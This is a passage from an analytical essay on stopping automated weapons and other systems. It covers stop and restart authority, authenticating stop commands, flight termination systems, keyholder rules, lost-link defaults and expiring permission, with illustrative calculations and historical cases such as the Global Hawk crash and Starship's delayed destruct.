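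Perez's study gives some evidence about who stops harmful AI systems in practice. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents without seeing each other's answers, and Perez resolved their disagreements. After setting aside 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, he found 241 stops among the remaining 1,213. Companies and other private bodies made 76 of them, government agencies 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. A technical cut-off inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, accounted for only 32.

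Nobody used a stop in 972 incidents. Perez judged that a stop was available in 340 of them and that none existed in the other 632. He attributed 506 of those 632 to missing legal or institutional authority and 126 to missing technology. The proportions reverse for systems that act by themselves, where technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. This fits air defence reasonably well, since an officer with full authority over a missile in flight still needs a way to send it a command.

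These figures are less certain than they look. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80 percent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 percent. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed 5. He also classed deepfakes and similar content as problems of missing law, which accounts for part of the large legal share. It is unclear what counts as a "stop." Perez includes Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018, but not a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots days after one ran into a child. He excludes the mall case because he considers the harm already complete, but that reason seems to apply to Uber too.

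Most of the incidents are civilian, though a few involve missile-defence systems. Because armed forces also keep many of their failures secret, the study gives no estimate of how often militaries fail to halt their systems. The stops it covers are mainly institutional, such as withdrawing a product or suspending a permit. These can ground a type of weapon, but they tend to take days, which is too slow to save an aircraft already under fire.

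Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve afterwards or when the system may resume. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires a "stop" button or something similar on high-risk systems but does not specify who may order a halt or on what evidence.

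### A disputed track

A junior operator may believe that the battery is tracking a friendly aircraft while the commander believes that an attack is under way. Both may be right, because friendly aircraft fly home during raids. A raid makes it more likely that any given track is hostile, but it does not establish whether this one is.

If the crew can hold fire on a single track, the dispute is fairly small. But if the only stop shuts down the whole battery, the operator is in effect asking the commander to leave everything undefended for the sake of one aircraft, and most commanders would refuse. Forces can therefore more safely entrust a narrow stop to junior people.

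How strong the operator's evidence must be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose, for illustration, that letting an attacker through would do five times as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft. Holding fire is the better choice only if the chance that the aircraft is friendly exceeds five in six, or about 83 percent. Suppose also that of 1,000 tracks the system labels hostile, 50 are friendly, and that operators object to 40 of those 50 and, mistakenly, to 30 of the 950 real attackers. Operators are then right in 40 of their 70 objections, or 57 percent. An objection therefore raises the chance that the aircraft is friendly from 5 percent to 57 percent, but this is still below 83 percent, so the commander should fire.

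If a second battery further back would destroy four out of five attackers that got past the first, the expected harm from holding fire falls to a fifth of what it was, and the threshold drops to 50 percent. The commander should now hold fire on the same objection from the same operator. Whether a junior operator's objection is enough to stop a battery from firing therefore depends partly on what other defenses are behind it, which the operator may not know.

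If the crew can hold for ten seconds, query the aircraft again and still have time to fire if it does not answer, the hold does little harm even when the operator is wrong. In such a case, letting the operator impose a ten-second hold that the commander can lift at any moment would provide most of the benefit of full stop authority. This arrangement fails if the commander lifts every hold by reflex, or if the aircraft is so close that the crew has only ten seconds to act.

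### Who may restart

Restart authority should be treated separately because stopping a system usually takes weaker evidence than trusting it again. Civil aviation has the clearest procedure. Within days of the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, China, the European regulator and finally the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft, before anyone had established the cause. The American order let planes already in the air fly to their next planned landing. The FAA lifted it twenty months later, after specifying the changes that every aircraft needed before it could fly again. Both this order and the 2013 grounding of the Boeing 787 over battery fires made the aircraft's return depend on proof that the risk had been removed. As Perez points out, neither set a return date or required the accident investigation to finish first.

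A military force can seldom wait twenty months to restart a system. A grounded airliner is harmless and its passengers can take another plane, but a halted battery may leave a city or an air base exposed. In 2003, the Army put its Patriot batteries on standby after the first of two shootdowns, but a battery shot down a second friendly aircraft days later. A launcher on standby does not fire, so someone must have reversed the stop and returned it to readiness.

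The local commander is a natural choice to decide on a restart because that person answers for whatever the battery fails to protect, but this responsibility also puts the commander under the most pressure to restart too early. Engineers can judge the fault better, but they do not bear the consequences if the base is left undefended and may wait for a certainty that nobody can provide. It seems sensible for engineers to state what went wrong, which functions they trust and what they could not explain, and for the commander to decide whether the threat justifies the remaining risk. If the officer who ordered the stop is available, the commander should at least hear that officer's reason before lifting the stop.

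The two sides of that decision can sometimes be put in the same units. Take a battery that has an unexplained tendency to label friendly aircraft as hostile, and suppose that:

- a raid that the battery would have defeated would kill 50 people, and has a 2 percent chance of arriving in any hour;
- the fault has a 0.1 percent chance in any hour of bringing down an airliner with 150 people aboard.

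Leaving the battery off then leads to an expected 1 death an hour, compared with 0.15 if it is on, so the commander should restart it. On a quiet day, when the chance of a raid is 0.01 percent an hour, leaving it off leads to only 0.005 expected deaths an hour, so it should stay off. These invented figures are far more precise than anything a commander would have, but they suggest a third option, closing the airspace to friendly and civilian aircraft. That removes most of the danger from the fault without repairing it, so the battery can come back on while the engineers work.

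A restart can also be partial. The crew might bring the battery back in manual mode, under weapons tight, or with a limit of one engagement before someone has to approve another. Meanwhile, neighbouring batteries or fighters can cover the gap if any can be spared, and the base can move its aircraft and send people to shelter. Whoever orders the stop should tell the units expected to provide this cover, since they may otherwise keep relying on the halted battery.

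People with authority to stop a system and people with authority to restart it can repeatedly override each other. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked the order, and the department withdrew it and issued another to the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that ruling because the injunction covered only the original order. A commander who restarts a battery and a safety officer who keeps halting it could get into a similar cycle during an air attack. One way to break the cycle is to require new evidence for a second stop, but if the same fault recurred, the crew would have new evidence and could stop the battery again.

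Someone also has to look after the system while it is stopped. In July 2013 a crew parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, held by hand brakes and air brakes. When the lead locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, not knowing that it was holding the train. With no locomotive running to supply them, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. A battery's relief crew could make the opposite mistake at a change of shift if it found the launchers on standby, saw no fault on the screen and made them ready to fire. A written note of the reason for the stop and the name of the person who may lift it would be an easy way to guard against that.

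## How the stop command is secured

Rules on who may order a stop work only if the system can distinguish those people from everyone else. An enemy who could forge a stop order that an air-defence battery accepted would not need to destroy the battery. Suppose the battery in the earlier example, which engages a target every 10 seconds, halts on a forged order during a raid, and its crew takes two minutes to discover the forgery and resume firing. Up to twelve attackers that the battery would have engaged get past in that time.

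A stop command needs an access control, such as a secret code, a metal key or a guarded console, so that only authorised people can use it. The same control can prevent a needed stop if someone loses the code or cannot find the person who holds it. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires both protection against unauthorised interference and clear procedures for operators to deactivate functions. Designers have to meet both requirements with the same command, and the directive leaves the method to them.

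### What authentication has to prove

A receiver should obey a stop order only after checking its origin, its integrity and its freshness.

| Check | What can happen without it | Usual method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | A stranger's order halts the battery, or an order meant for another unit does | A secret key that sender and receiver share | People have to deliver, guard and replace the keys |
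| Integrity | "Halt battery 3" arrives as "halt battery 8" | A check value calculated from the whole message | A longer message, and equipment to test it |
| Freshness | A recording of yesterday's order halts the battery today | A counter or clock reading inside the message | Both ends have to stay in step |

The Range Commanders Council, which sets common standards for American test ranges, wanted a safer way to send the command that destroys an errant rocket. Its *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study* (2002) proposes a message containing the command, a counter, and identifiers for the range, transmitter and vehicle, all encrypted together.

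Electronic checks take little time. At Cape Canaveral, the Range Commanders Council study put the time from pressing the button to the receiver's response at 262 milliseconds in the ordinary mode and 1,060 in the secure mode for uncrewed vehicles. In the extra 0.8 seconds, a rocket moving at an illustrative 2 kilometres a second travels 1.6 kilometres, which may matter if it is heading for a town. The same delay hardly matters for a battery with a stop time of 50 seconds. Human steps, such as finding a code card and reading it to someone who compares it with another card, would take most of the ten seconds that the battery's crew spent on authentication.

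Crews can complete some of those steps beforehand. An operator who proves their identity at the start of a shift and stays at a guarded console can order a stop immediately. However, anyone who takes over that console can also stop the battery.

Distributing the keys is harder. For secure flights, the National Security Agency (NSA) assigned the codes, and technicians loaded them into the receiver, the consoles and the transmitters with approved devices. To keep the operational codes secret, ranges never broadcast them before launch and tested the radio link with a harmless command instead. The real command might therefore be broadcast for the first time in an emergency. The NSA found the procedures "cumbersome and unmanageable for practical use" and recommended a new system that relied more on cryptography and less on people following rules.

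Keys also go out of date. If each of ten batteries has a 1 percent chance of still holding last week's key, there is nearly a 10 percent chance that at least one will reject a genuine order to halt. Giving all ten the same permanent key would avoid this, but an enemy who captured one battery might then be able to halt the other nine.

### Locks on starting

The best-known locks on weapons prevent people from using them. A permissive action link, for example, is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. It protects the weapon in storage and transit and, as War on the Rocks explains, keeps anyone who gets hold of it from detonating it. The United States first fitted these locks in the 1960s, to weapons it kept overseas. Sherman Frankel's *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990)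 reports that thousands of American naval weapons still had none in 1990 and that the navy relied on human procedures alone. One such procedure, the two-person rule, keeps a single officer from using the weapon out of malice or by mistake.

A nuclear weapon stays unused if the code is missing or the second officer does not turn up, which is the safe outcome in peacetime. The same lock on a stop command would be dangerous, because a weapon already attacking the wrong targets would continue while people looked for the code.

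Nuclear locks can be opened quickly. According to an Arms Control Association article, a missile can reach the United States in 30 minutes from the other side of the world, or in 15 from a submarine nearby, so American forces have to be able to respond within that time. Blair (2020) writes in *Loose Cannons* that the command system was meant to "speedily enable, not block" a launch ordered by the president. The launch order itself contains the authentication and unlock codes, so the crews do not have to request them separately. A stop command could also include its codes, because a battery's crew should not have to ask one headquarters for permission to halt and another for the code.

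### Destroying an errant rocket

Test ranges have decades of experience with stop commands that must work quickly and that outsiders must not be able to send. A rocket or test aircraft may carry a flight termination system, which ends the flight if the vehicle threatens people. Depending on the vehicle, the system may rupture the fuel tanks, cut the thrust or move the control surfaces so that an aircraft can no longer glide.

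The Range Commanders Council's *FTS Commonality*, a standard issued in June 2025, sets the requirements for a flight termination system. Once termination begins, nobody can cancel it. No single failure may prevent it, so engineers duplicate the active parts, give each set its own power and cables, and mount the two sets apart. The system must also work when the vehicle's other systems have failed. Its software may contain no hidden features, and independent reviewers must check it.

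The standard allows most ranges a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the termination action. Ranges must also account for delays in their tracking data, displays and transmitters, and for the safety officer's reaction time. Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* says that an officer has only about 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, which is still about ten times the 250-millisecond limit.

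A rocket's flight termination system must be at least 0.999 reliable, with 95 percent confidence. Proving that by trial alone would take about 3,000 consecutive successful terminations. Destroying that many rockets would be too expensive, so the Range Commanders Council standard treats the requirement as met if engineers follow its rules for design and testing. Testing a weapon's stop command would pose a similar problem if each use destroyed the weapon.

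The standard is stricter about missed stops than about false ones. No single fault may prevent a termination, but a fault that could trigger one is acceptable if it would not endanger people and the vehicle's owner formally accepts the risk to the mission. This rule is reasonable on a test range, where a false stop usually means losing a vehicle and some months of work. It would be a poor rule for a battery, because the people the battery defends could die after a false stop.

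The range's safety staff, not the rocket's owner, control the consoles and their keys. The owner has spent years on the rocket and may want to wait a few more seconds before ending the flight. Armed forces could separate the roles in the same way by giving a stop key to an officer outside the battery's crew.

Launch ranges are now replacing the officer who sends the destruct command with a computer on the rocket. According to NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024), the software uses live flight data and pre-written rules to decide whether to end the flight. Mobility Engineering reports that American federal ranges would require such units from 2025. Because the rocket needs no radio command to destroy itself, an enemy has no command to forge, but engineers must protect the rules from tampering and error. The method suits rockets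 because a safe flight corridor is easy to define in advance. A rule that recognises when a weapon has chosen the wrong target would be much harder to write, and it might rely on the same faulty sensors as the weapon.

### Global Hawk and Starship

On March 29, 1999, a Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance drone, was flying normally at 41,000 feet over California when it shut down its engine, rolled onto its back and dived into the desert. NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system* (1999) records that the drone had received commands to arm and destruct from a range unrelated to the flight. The crash injured nobody but destroyed the $45 million aircraft.

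The signal came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where a team was testing a transmitter for Global Hawk flights planned for the following month. Norris, who interviewed the programme's manager, puts the distance at more than 250 kilometres. Flight International reports that ranges had to coordinate radio frequencies only with others in the same training area, and Nellis was in a different area from Edwards, the base flying the drone. At that altitude the drone could pick up signals from both bases. According to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*, it could not distinguish the Nellis team's command from one sent by its own team.

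The drone had no way to check that the command came from its own range and was meant for it. The names of the range, transmitter and vehicle in the 2002 design would provide that check. No enemy was involved, the people at Nellis were authorized to test their transmitter, and the command arrived intact and was not a recording. Requiring an arm command before the destruct command did not help, because both came from Nellis. A two-step command can prevent an accident at one console, but it does not replace a second person with a separate key.

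Two and a half years later, a US Army target missile was lost about 55 seconds into its flight. NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001) attributes the loss to "an inadvertent destruct action". Tow (2011), in *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, cites both losses as reasons for developing an encrypted system, since the older systems in common use were "secure but not encrypted". Encryption would not stop an authorised operator from sending a valid command by mistake.

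Production versions of the new equipment first flew operationally in July 2010, more than eleven years after the Global Hawk crash. *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow and Arce, 2008) describes an earlier demonstration in which the equipment terminated an air-to-air missile. By March 2011, Tow had counted about 80 operations, half of them on the ground, with no failures. This record is encouraging, but even if all 80 operations had tested the whole system, they would establish a reliability of only about 96 percent at the confidence level the standard uses.

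On April 20, 2023, leaking propellant on SpaceX's Starship rocket caused fires that cut the connection to its main flight computer (Spaceflight Now, *FAA concludes Starship mishap investigation, 63 corrective actions needed before second flight*). Most of the engines lost communication, and the rocket went out of control. Its automatic safety system issued a destruct command, but the rocket broke up only after "an unexpected delay", the FAA (2023) wrote in a letter to the company. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, put the delay at nearly a minute, according to Fortune (2023).

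Nobody had to find a key or send a radio signal, so the minute's delay came after the command. Testing against the American standard's 250-millisecond limit would not necessarily have revealed the problem, because the limit covers only the time until the termination action, and a system could meet it and still leave the rocket in one piece. Tests of a stop therefore need to measure the time until the danger has ended. SpaceX later said it had upgraded the system, and the corrective actions after the flight included more analysis and testing of it.

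The fires also show why ranges want termination systems to be independent. If the stop had relied on the flight computer to shut down the engines, the same fault that made it necessary would have kept it from reaching most of them.

### How many keyholders

Better equipment does not settle how many people should have to agree to a stop. Suppose three people hold keys, and each can be reached in time with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of reaching at least *k* of them is the sum, for every *i* from *k* to 3, of

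C(3, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(3 − *i*)

where C(3, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from three. If a stop needs two keys and *p* is 0.9, the chance of reaching exactly two people is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 0.243, and the chance of reaching all three is 0.9³, or 0.729. The stop succeeds with probability 0.972.

The same formula gives the risk of a false stop. In the table, each key has a 1 percent chance of being misused in a given year by a thief, a disloyal officer or someone making an honest mistake. All the inputs are illustrative.

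| Keys needed | Stop succeeds if each holder is reachable with probability 0.9 | Stop succeeds if that probability is 0.6 | Chance of a false stop in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.999 | 0.936 | About 3% |
| Any two of three | 0.972 | 0.648 | About 0.03% |
| All three | 0.729 | 0.216 | 0.0001% |

When the keyholders are easy to reach, requiring a second key cuts false stops by a factor of about 100 and lowers the chance of a successful stop by less than 3 percentage points. The same rule lowers that chance by almost 29 points when the keyholders are hard to reach.

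The better rule also depends on how often the system needs stopping. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it will need stopping during the year. With reachable keyholders, requiring two keys is better than requiring one unless a missed stop does more than about 11 times the harm of a false stop. If keyholders are reachable only 60 percent of the time, that threshold falls to about 1. A force that wants a two-person rule on its stop commands should therefore start by using duty rosters and telephones to make keyholders easier to reach. Requiring all three keys is seldom worthwhile. Even with reachable keyholders, it is better than requiring two only if a false stop does more than about 80 times the harm of a missed one.

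In a crisis, keyholders' absences often share a cause, but these figures treat them as independent. All three keyholders may work in the same command post, use the same telephone network or be in the same meeting. An attack that makes a battery malfunction might also cut off everyone who could stop the battery. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) addressed the same danger in launch equipment by requiring engineers to account for any single cause that could disable both a component and its backup.

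Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that one event makes all three keyholders unreachable, and that otherwise each is reachable with probability 0.9. If any one key is enough, the stop succeeds with probability 0.899, compared with 0.999 without the shared risk. Adding more keyholders at the same site could not raise this above 0.9, but moving one of the three to another site with a separate link could.

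Misuse can have a shared cause too. A thief might copy all three codes from one safe, or a forged report might persuade all three people at once. If the chance of this is 0.1 percent a year, the risk of a false stop when all three keys are needed rises a thousandfold, from 0.0001 percent to 0.1 percent. The risk when two keys are enough would be about 0.13 percent, so requiring the third would add almost no protection. Keyholders therefore need separate safes and separate sources of information.

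### Recalling a nuclear missile

Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked why an American range officer could destroy a missile on a test flight while nobody could destroy a nuclear-armed one launched by mistake. The United States and the Soviet Union had each promised in a 1971 agreement to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a weapon launched by accident or without authority. Nearly twenty years later, Frankel could find no official American study of how to do it.

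Frankel proposed a "destructive action link", a receiver on each missile that would destroy the missile when sent a secret code. Satellites would detect the launch and relay the code. He calculated that a satellite transmitter would need no more than about 12 watts, so power was no obstacle, though the satellites and the changes to the warheads would be expensive. Disarming the warhead would be cheaper, but Frankel thought this insufficient on its own, because the country under threat might fire back unless it could see that the weapon was gone.

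The military had long objected that an enemy might obtain the codes. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes an earlier warning by General Thomas Power, who led the US Air Force's Strategic Air Command, that a recall device would create "a fail-disable potential". It also quotes the writer Eric Schlosser, who says Strategic Air Command refused to put the destruct mechanisms of test missiles on operational ones because it feared the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in flight. A country whose missiles could be destroyed this way would have lost its deterrent, possibly without knowing it.

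Frankel answered that the code would be a random number with 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion possibilities, and that the missile would accept only a few attempts. With 100 attempts, an enemy would have about one chance in 43 million of guessing the code.

To change the codes safely, the missile field and the control centre would share a second random number, used once to disguise the new code in transit. In Frankel's six-digit example, the new code is 011010 and the shared number is 110110. Writing 1 where the digits agree and 0 where they differ gives 010011. An eavesdropper who intercepts this learns nothing about the code. The centre compares 010011 with 110110 in the same way and recovers 011010. This keeps the code secret but does not protect it from being altered. If one digit changed on the way, the centre would store a wrong code and its destruct order would fail,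 so the system would need a separate check that the code arrived unchanged.

Spies were a harder problem, and Frankel conceded that no general principle could eliminate the risk from them. He suggested storing the codes in groups at separate sites, so that no single theft would expose the whole force. He also suggested splitting each code into parts and requiring some minimum number of them to rebuild it, as in the two-of-three rule.

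Frankel's last answer was a "disable code". Once leaders had irrevocably decided on a nuclear attack, they could send this code to switch off the destruct receivers. Nobody could switch the receivers back on remotely, so stolen destruct codes would be useless. Frankel argued that a country needs to recall missiles mainly in peacetime or during a crisis, and needs to protect them from false recall mainly after a deliberate launch. It can therefore keep the stop command working until its leaders commit to an attack, and then disable it.

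Frankel went too far in concluding that national security gave no scientific, cryptographic or logical grounds for rejecting the idea. The disable code is another secret to guard, because someone who launched a missile without authority could use it to make the missile impossible to recall. Frankel would have reduced this risk by keeping the disable codes high in the chain of command. But senior leaders would then have to send the code to every missile they had launched, in the middle of a nuclear war, and any missile they missed would remain vulnerable. They could send it before launch instead, but then they could not recall the missiles if they changed their minds.

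Another objection was that a president who believed missiles could be recalled might be readier to launch them. Frankel mentions the worry that leaders would "play chicken" and thinks the record of the previous forty years makes this unlikely. Yet he also argues that the roughly 20 minutes a missile spends in flight would give leaders more time to confirm an attack, which would make a policy of launching on warning more credible. If the policy becomes more credible because leaders would be more willing to launch, the stop command adds a danger as well as removing one. Any commander with a good stop command might likewise switch on a weapon they would otherwise have left off.

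Frankel's answer about timing works poorly for air defence. A battery may shoot at a friendly aircraft while it is holding off a raid, so its crew cannot disable the stop command when the fighting starts. The codes have to stay secure while the battery is in use.

### Matching the keys to the harm

A system can secure different kinds of stop differently. For example, it could require one key for a pause that the crew can reverse and two keys to destroy the system.

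Suppose each of three keyholders can be reached with probability 0.6 within ten seconds and 0.9 within two minutes (illustrative figures). If every stop takes two keys, the chance of halting the system within ten seconds is 0.648. If one key can pause the system and two are needed for anything more drastic, the chance of pausing it within ten seconds is 0.936, and the chance of reaching two keyholders within two minutes is 0.972. The risk of a false pause is then about 3 percent a year, but the risk of false destruction remains about 0.03 percent.

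The number of keys should depend on the harm a false command would do and on the time available. One possible scheme for a battery is:

| Command | Harm if someone sends it wrongly | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the battery | A gap in the defence until the crew lifts the pause | One |
| Abort one interceptor in flight | A wasted missile, and perhaps an attacker that gets through | One |
| Resume firing after a pause | A faulty battery may fire at friendly aircraft again | Two |
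| Destroy the battery or erase its software | The loss of the battery for the rest of the battle | Two, held at different sites |

Aborting an interceptor takes only one key, even though an abort is irreversible, because there may be only seconds to save the aircraft the interceptor is approaching. Resuming fire is a kind of start, so it takes two keys. If it took one, an enemy or a careless officer acting alone could cancel a justified stop. During a raid, a commander might reasonably require only one key to resume fire.

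A rocket under power cannot pause in flight, which is one reason ranges make termination final. A drone can circle while it has fuel, and Frankel suggested that a cruise missile could turn towards an empty stretch of ocean. NASA (2023) advises designers of crewed rockets to arm the destruct system only when it is about to be fired, so that a stray signal at any other time has no effect. A weapon that can circle could follow the same rule, with one key to send it into a holding pattern and a second to arm its destruct charge.

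An enemy who stole a single pause key could still pause a battery each time its crew restarted it. The software could limit each key to one pause an hour and require a second person to approve any more. That would limit the damage from a stolen key, but a genuine keyholder who saw the same fault return ten minutes later would have to find a colleague before pausing the battery again.

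## When the stop order cannot reach the weapon

A stop order with the right keys still has to reach the weapon. An enemy may jam the radio link, the weapon may fly over the horizon, or its operators may stay silent so that nobody can locate their transmitter. In each case the weapon receives nothing, just as it does when all is well and nobody has anything to send. Designers therefore have to decide before launch what the weapon will do without contact.

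### Defaults for a lost link

A weapon that loses contact can continue its mission, return, circle and wait, disarm, or destroy itself. Each of these is safe on some missions and dangerous on others.

| Default | Where it is fairly safe | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | A weapon seconds from a target that a person chose | A weapon that searches a wide area for its own targets |
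| Return | A reusable drone that can still navigate | A route over friendly guns or a border, or jammed navigation |
| Circle and wait | An aircraft with spare fuel in empty airspace | Crowded airspace, or an outage longer than the fuel lasts |
| Disarm and stop | A mine, or a ground robot away from traffic | An air-defence battery during a raid, or a boat in a busy channel |
| Self-destruct | A munition over open sea or empty ground | Anything above a town or its own troops |

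Returning home may be an unreliable default for an aircraft that loses its control link, because whatever cut the link may also have disabled its satellite navigation. Ukrainian jamming has disrupted satellite-guided weapons so effectively that some Russian drones now navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

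On September 13, 2009, the US Air Force lost control of a Reaper, a large armed drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. The drone was on course to leave the country, according to the US Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. A spokesman quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* said that commanders gave the order to engage only "after exhausting all options" to regain control. An F-15E fighter pilot then shot out the Reaper's engine with a missile. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, citing a New York Times report on leaked Pentagon documents, adds that the drone's controller regained control at the last minute and steered it into a remote mountainside. The Air Force had no reports of civilian injuries.

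The fighter was a second way to stop the drone that did not depend on its receiver. It worked against a single large aircraft over thinly populated land, with a fighter base close enough to help. A force could hardly assign a fighter to every small drone it launches. The link came back just after the missile hit. A longer wait might have saved the Reaper, but it might equally have let an armed drone cross into Tajikistan.

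An automatic stop caused trouble for the US Navy's drone boats in May 2025. As the Navy was trying to launch 30 of them, the boats rejected their inputs and idled. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post that draws on a Wall Street Journal report, describes them as "dead" in the water and a potential hazard to other vessels. Sailors were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

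Two months later, off California, a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials worked on the software fault, a second drone boat hit it and vaulted over its deck, according to a Reuters report that Dawn published as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). In the video described in The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025), the second boat appears to continue on its course. Weeks before the collision, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated, capsized the support boat pulling it and threw the captain into the water. A source told Reuters that software failures and human error caused both accidents, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software.

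Nobody reported jamming in these trials, so they are better evidence about safe states than about lost links. A motionless boat is harmless on an empty sea, but it is an obstacle to fast boats nearby that have not detected that it stopped. The accident under tow suggests that a stopped machine should also be unable to restart while people are working beside it.

Designers can also put several defaults in sequence. A drone might suspend its attacks as soon as it loses contact, circle for two minutes, and then fly home. If it could not navigate, it would come down in an area its operators chose before launch. Suspending attacks first makes sense because it is easy to reverse if the link returns.

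### Permission that expires

Time-limited permission builds the stop into the weapon's ordinary operation. It works in five steps:

1. Before the mission, the crew sets a time limit of *L* seconds and chooses a safe state.
2. During the mission, the control station sends a renewal every second or so. The weapon authenticates each one, so that an enemy cannot keep it running with a recording.
3. Every valid renewal resets a countdown to *L*.
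4. If the countdown reaches zero, the weapon enters its safe state without waiting for an order.
5. If contact returns, someone with restart authority decides whether to give permission again.

The weapon therefore stops within *L* seconds of the last renewal, even if the crew is dead or the enemy has destroyed the transmitter. If *L* is 60 and the faulty battery from the earlier example engages a wrong target every 10 seconds, it can engage no more than six after the last renewal.

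This protection doesn't help while the link works and nobody has noticed the fault, because the renewals keep coming and the battery keeps firing. If the console sends renewals automatically, they show only that the console is on. Requiring a person to press a button for each renewal would be a better check, although someone who does this every minute for a whole shift will soon do it without thinking.

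The drawback is false stops, because most links come back by themselves. Suppose outages last τ seconds on average and follow an exponential distribution, which means that an outage is equally likely to end in the next second however long it has already lasted. The chance that a given outage outlasts the permission, and so halts a system that was working properly, is

P(false stop) = e^(−*L*/τ)

With an illustrative τ of 20 seconds, the faulty or sound battery would behave as follows:

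| Time limit *L* | Chance that one outage causes a false stop | Chance of at least one false stop in ten outages | Most wrong engagements after the last renewal, if faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 61% | Over 99% | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 37% | 99% | 2 |
| 60 seconds | 5% | 40% | 6 |
| 120 seconds | 0.2% | 2% | 12 |

A 5 percent risk of a needless shutdown may be tolerable for one outage, but a battery that loses contact ten times in a night would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one such shutdown.

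### Choosing the limit under heavy jamming

To keep the risk of a false stop at 5 percent per outage, *L* has to be about three times the average outage. If jamming lasts ten minutes on average, *L* is half an hour. The battery in the example would run out of missiles after 160 seconds, long before that limit stopped it. With *L* at 60 seconds, 90 percent of outages would halt the battery, and an enemy could halt it by jamming, without forging a stop order.

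The exponential formula also makes the choice of *L* look easier than it is. If outages followed it, the expected remaining wait after 20 seconds of silence would still be τ. If the risk from a fault also stayed constant from second to second, a designer who thought it worth waiting at the start would have the same reason to keep waiting later, so the best limit would be either zero or no limit at all.

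Intermediate limits on silence make sense because outages have different causes. Suppose nine outages in ten are brief fades that last 5 seconds on average, and the rest are jamming that lasts ten minutes on average. After 30 seconds of silence, the cause is 98 percent likely to be jamming, and the expected wait is nearly ten more minutes. With a 30-second limit, about 10 percent of outages cause a false stop. Doubling the limit to 60 seconds lowers this only to 9 percent, because nearly all the fades have already ended by 30 seconds.

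On these figures, setting the limit just beyond the ordinary fades is sensible. An engineer who knew only the average outage, about 65 seconds, and assumed outage lengths were exponentially distributed would expect 63 percent of outages to cause a false stop at the 30-second limit. That engineer would probably choose a much longer limit and gain very little from it. Forces therefore need records of how long individual outages last, preferably from places where someone is trying to jam the signal.

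No choice of *L* prevents the false stops that jamming causes. Making the stop less drastic helps more than adjusting *L*. A drone could lose its permission to attack after 30 seconds but keep its permission to fly for an hour, long enough to get home. A battery that loses contact with its sector headquarters still has a crew on site, so it could switch to manual fire when its permission expires and still defend itself. Where the link is always bad, a limit on the number of engagements may be more useful than a time limit.

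Attack drones tend to lose contact close to the target, where the enemy has put its jammers, so a formula for random outages doesn't help set how long a drone may go without contact before it aborts. Suppose the link always fails 30 seconds before impact. A limit of 20 seconds would then abort every attack, while a limit of 40 seconds would abort none. The commander has to decide whether a person can judge the target well enough from 30 seconds away, since nobody will be able to call off the attack after that.

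### Mines that disarm themselves

Governments faced this problem with sea mines more than a century ago. A mine stays dangerous after the people who laid it leave, and a drifting one can end up in a shipping lane. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them" (text published by the US State Department). Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless once they miss.

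The one-hour limit starts when control of the mine is lost, not when the mine is laid, which makes the rule a close precursor to time-limited permission. An hour would be too long for a drone. In that time, a mine drifts 3 kilometres in a current of 3 kilometres an hour, while a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour could reach and attack a different city.

The convention was legally weak. It binds states only if every country fighting in the war is a party, and countries without suitable mines promised to convert the ones they had "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The journal article *Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* states that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 and does not cover modern mines that detonate without contact, but concludes that it influenced customary law on sea mines.

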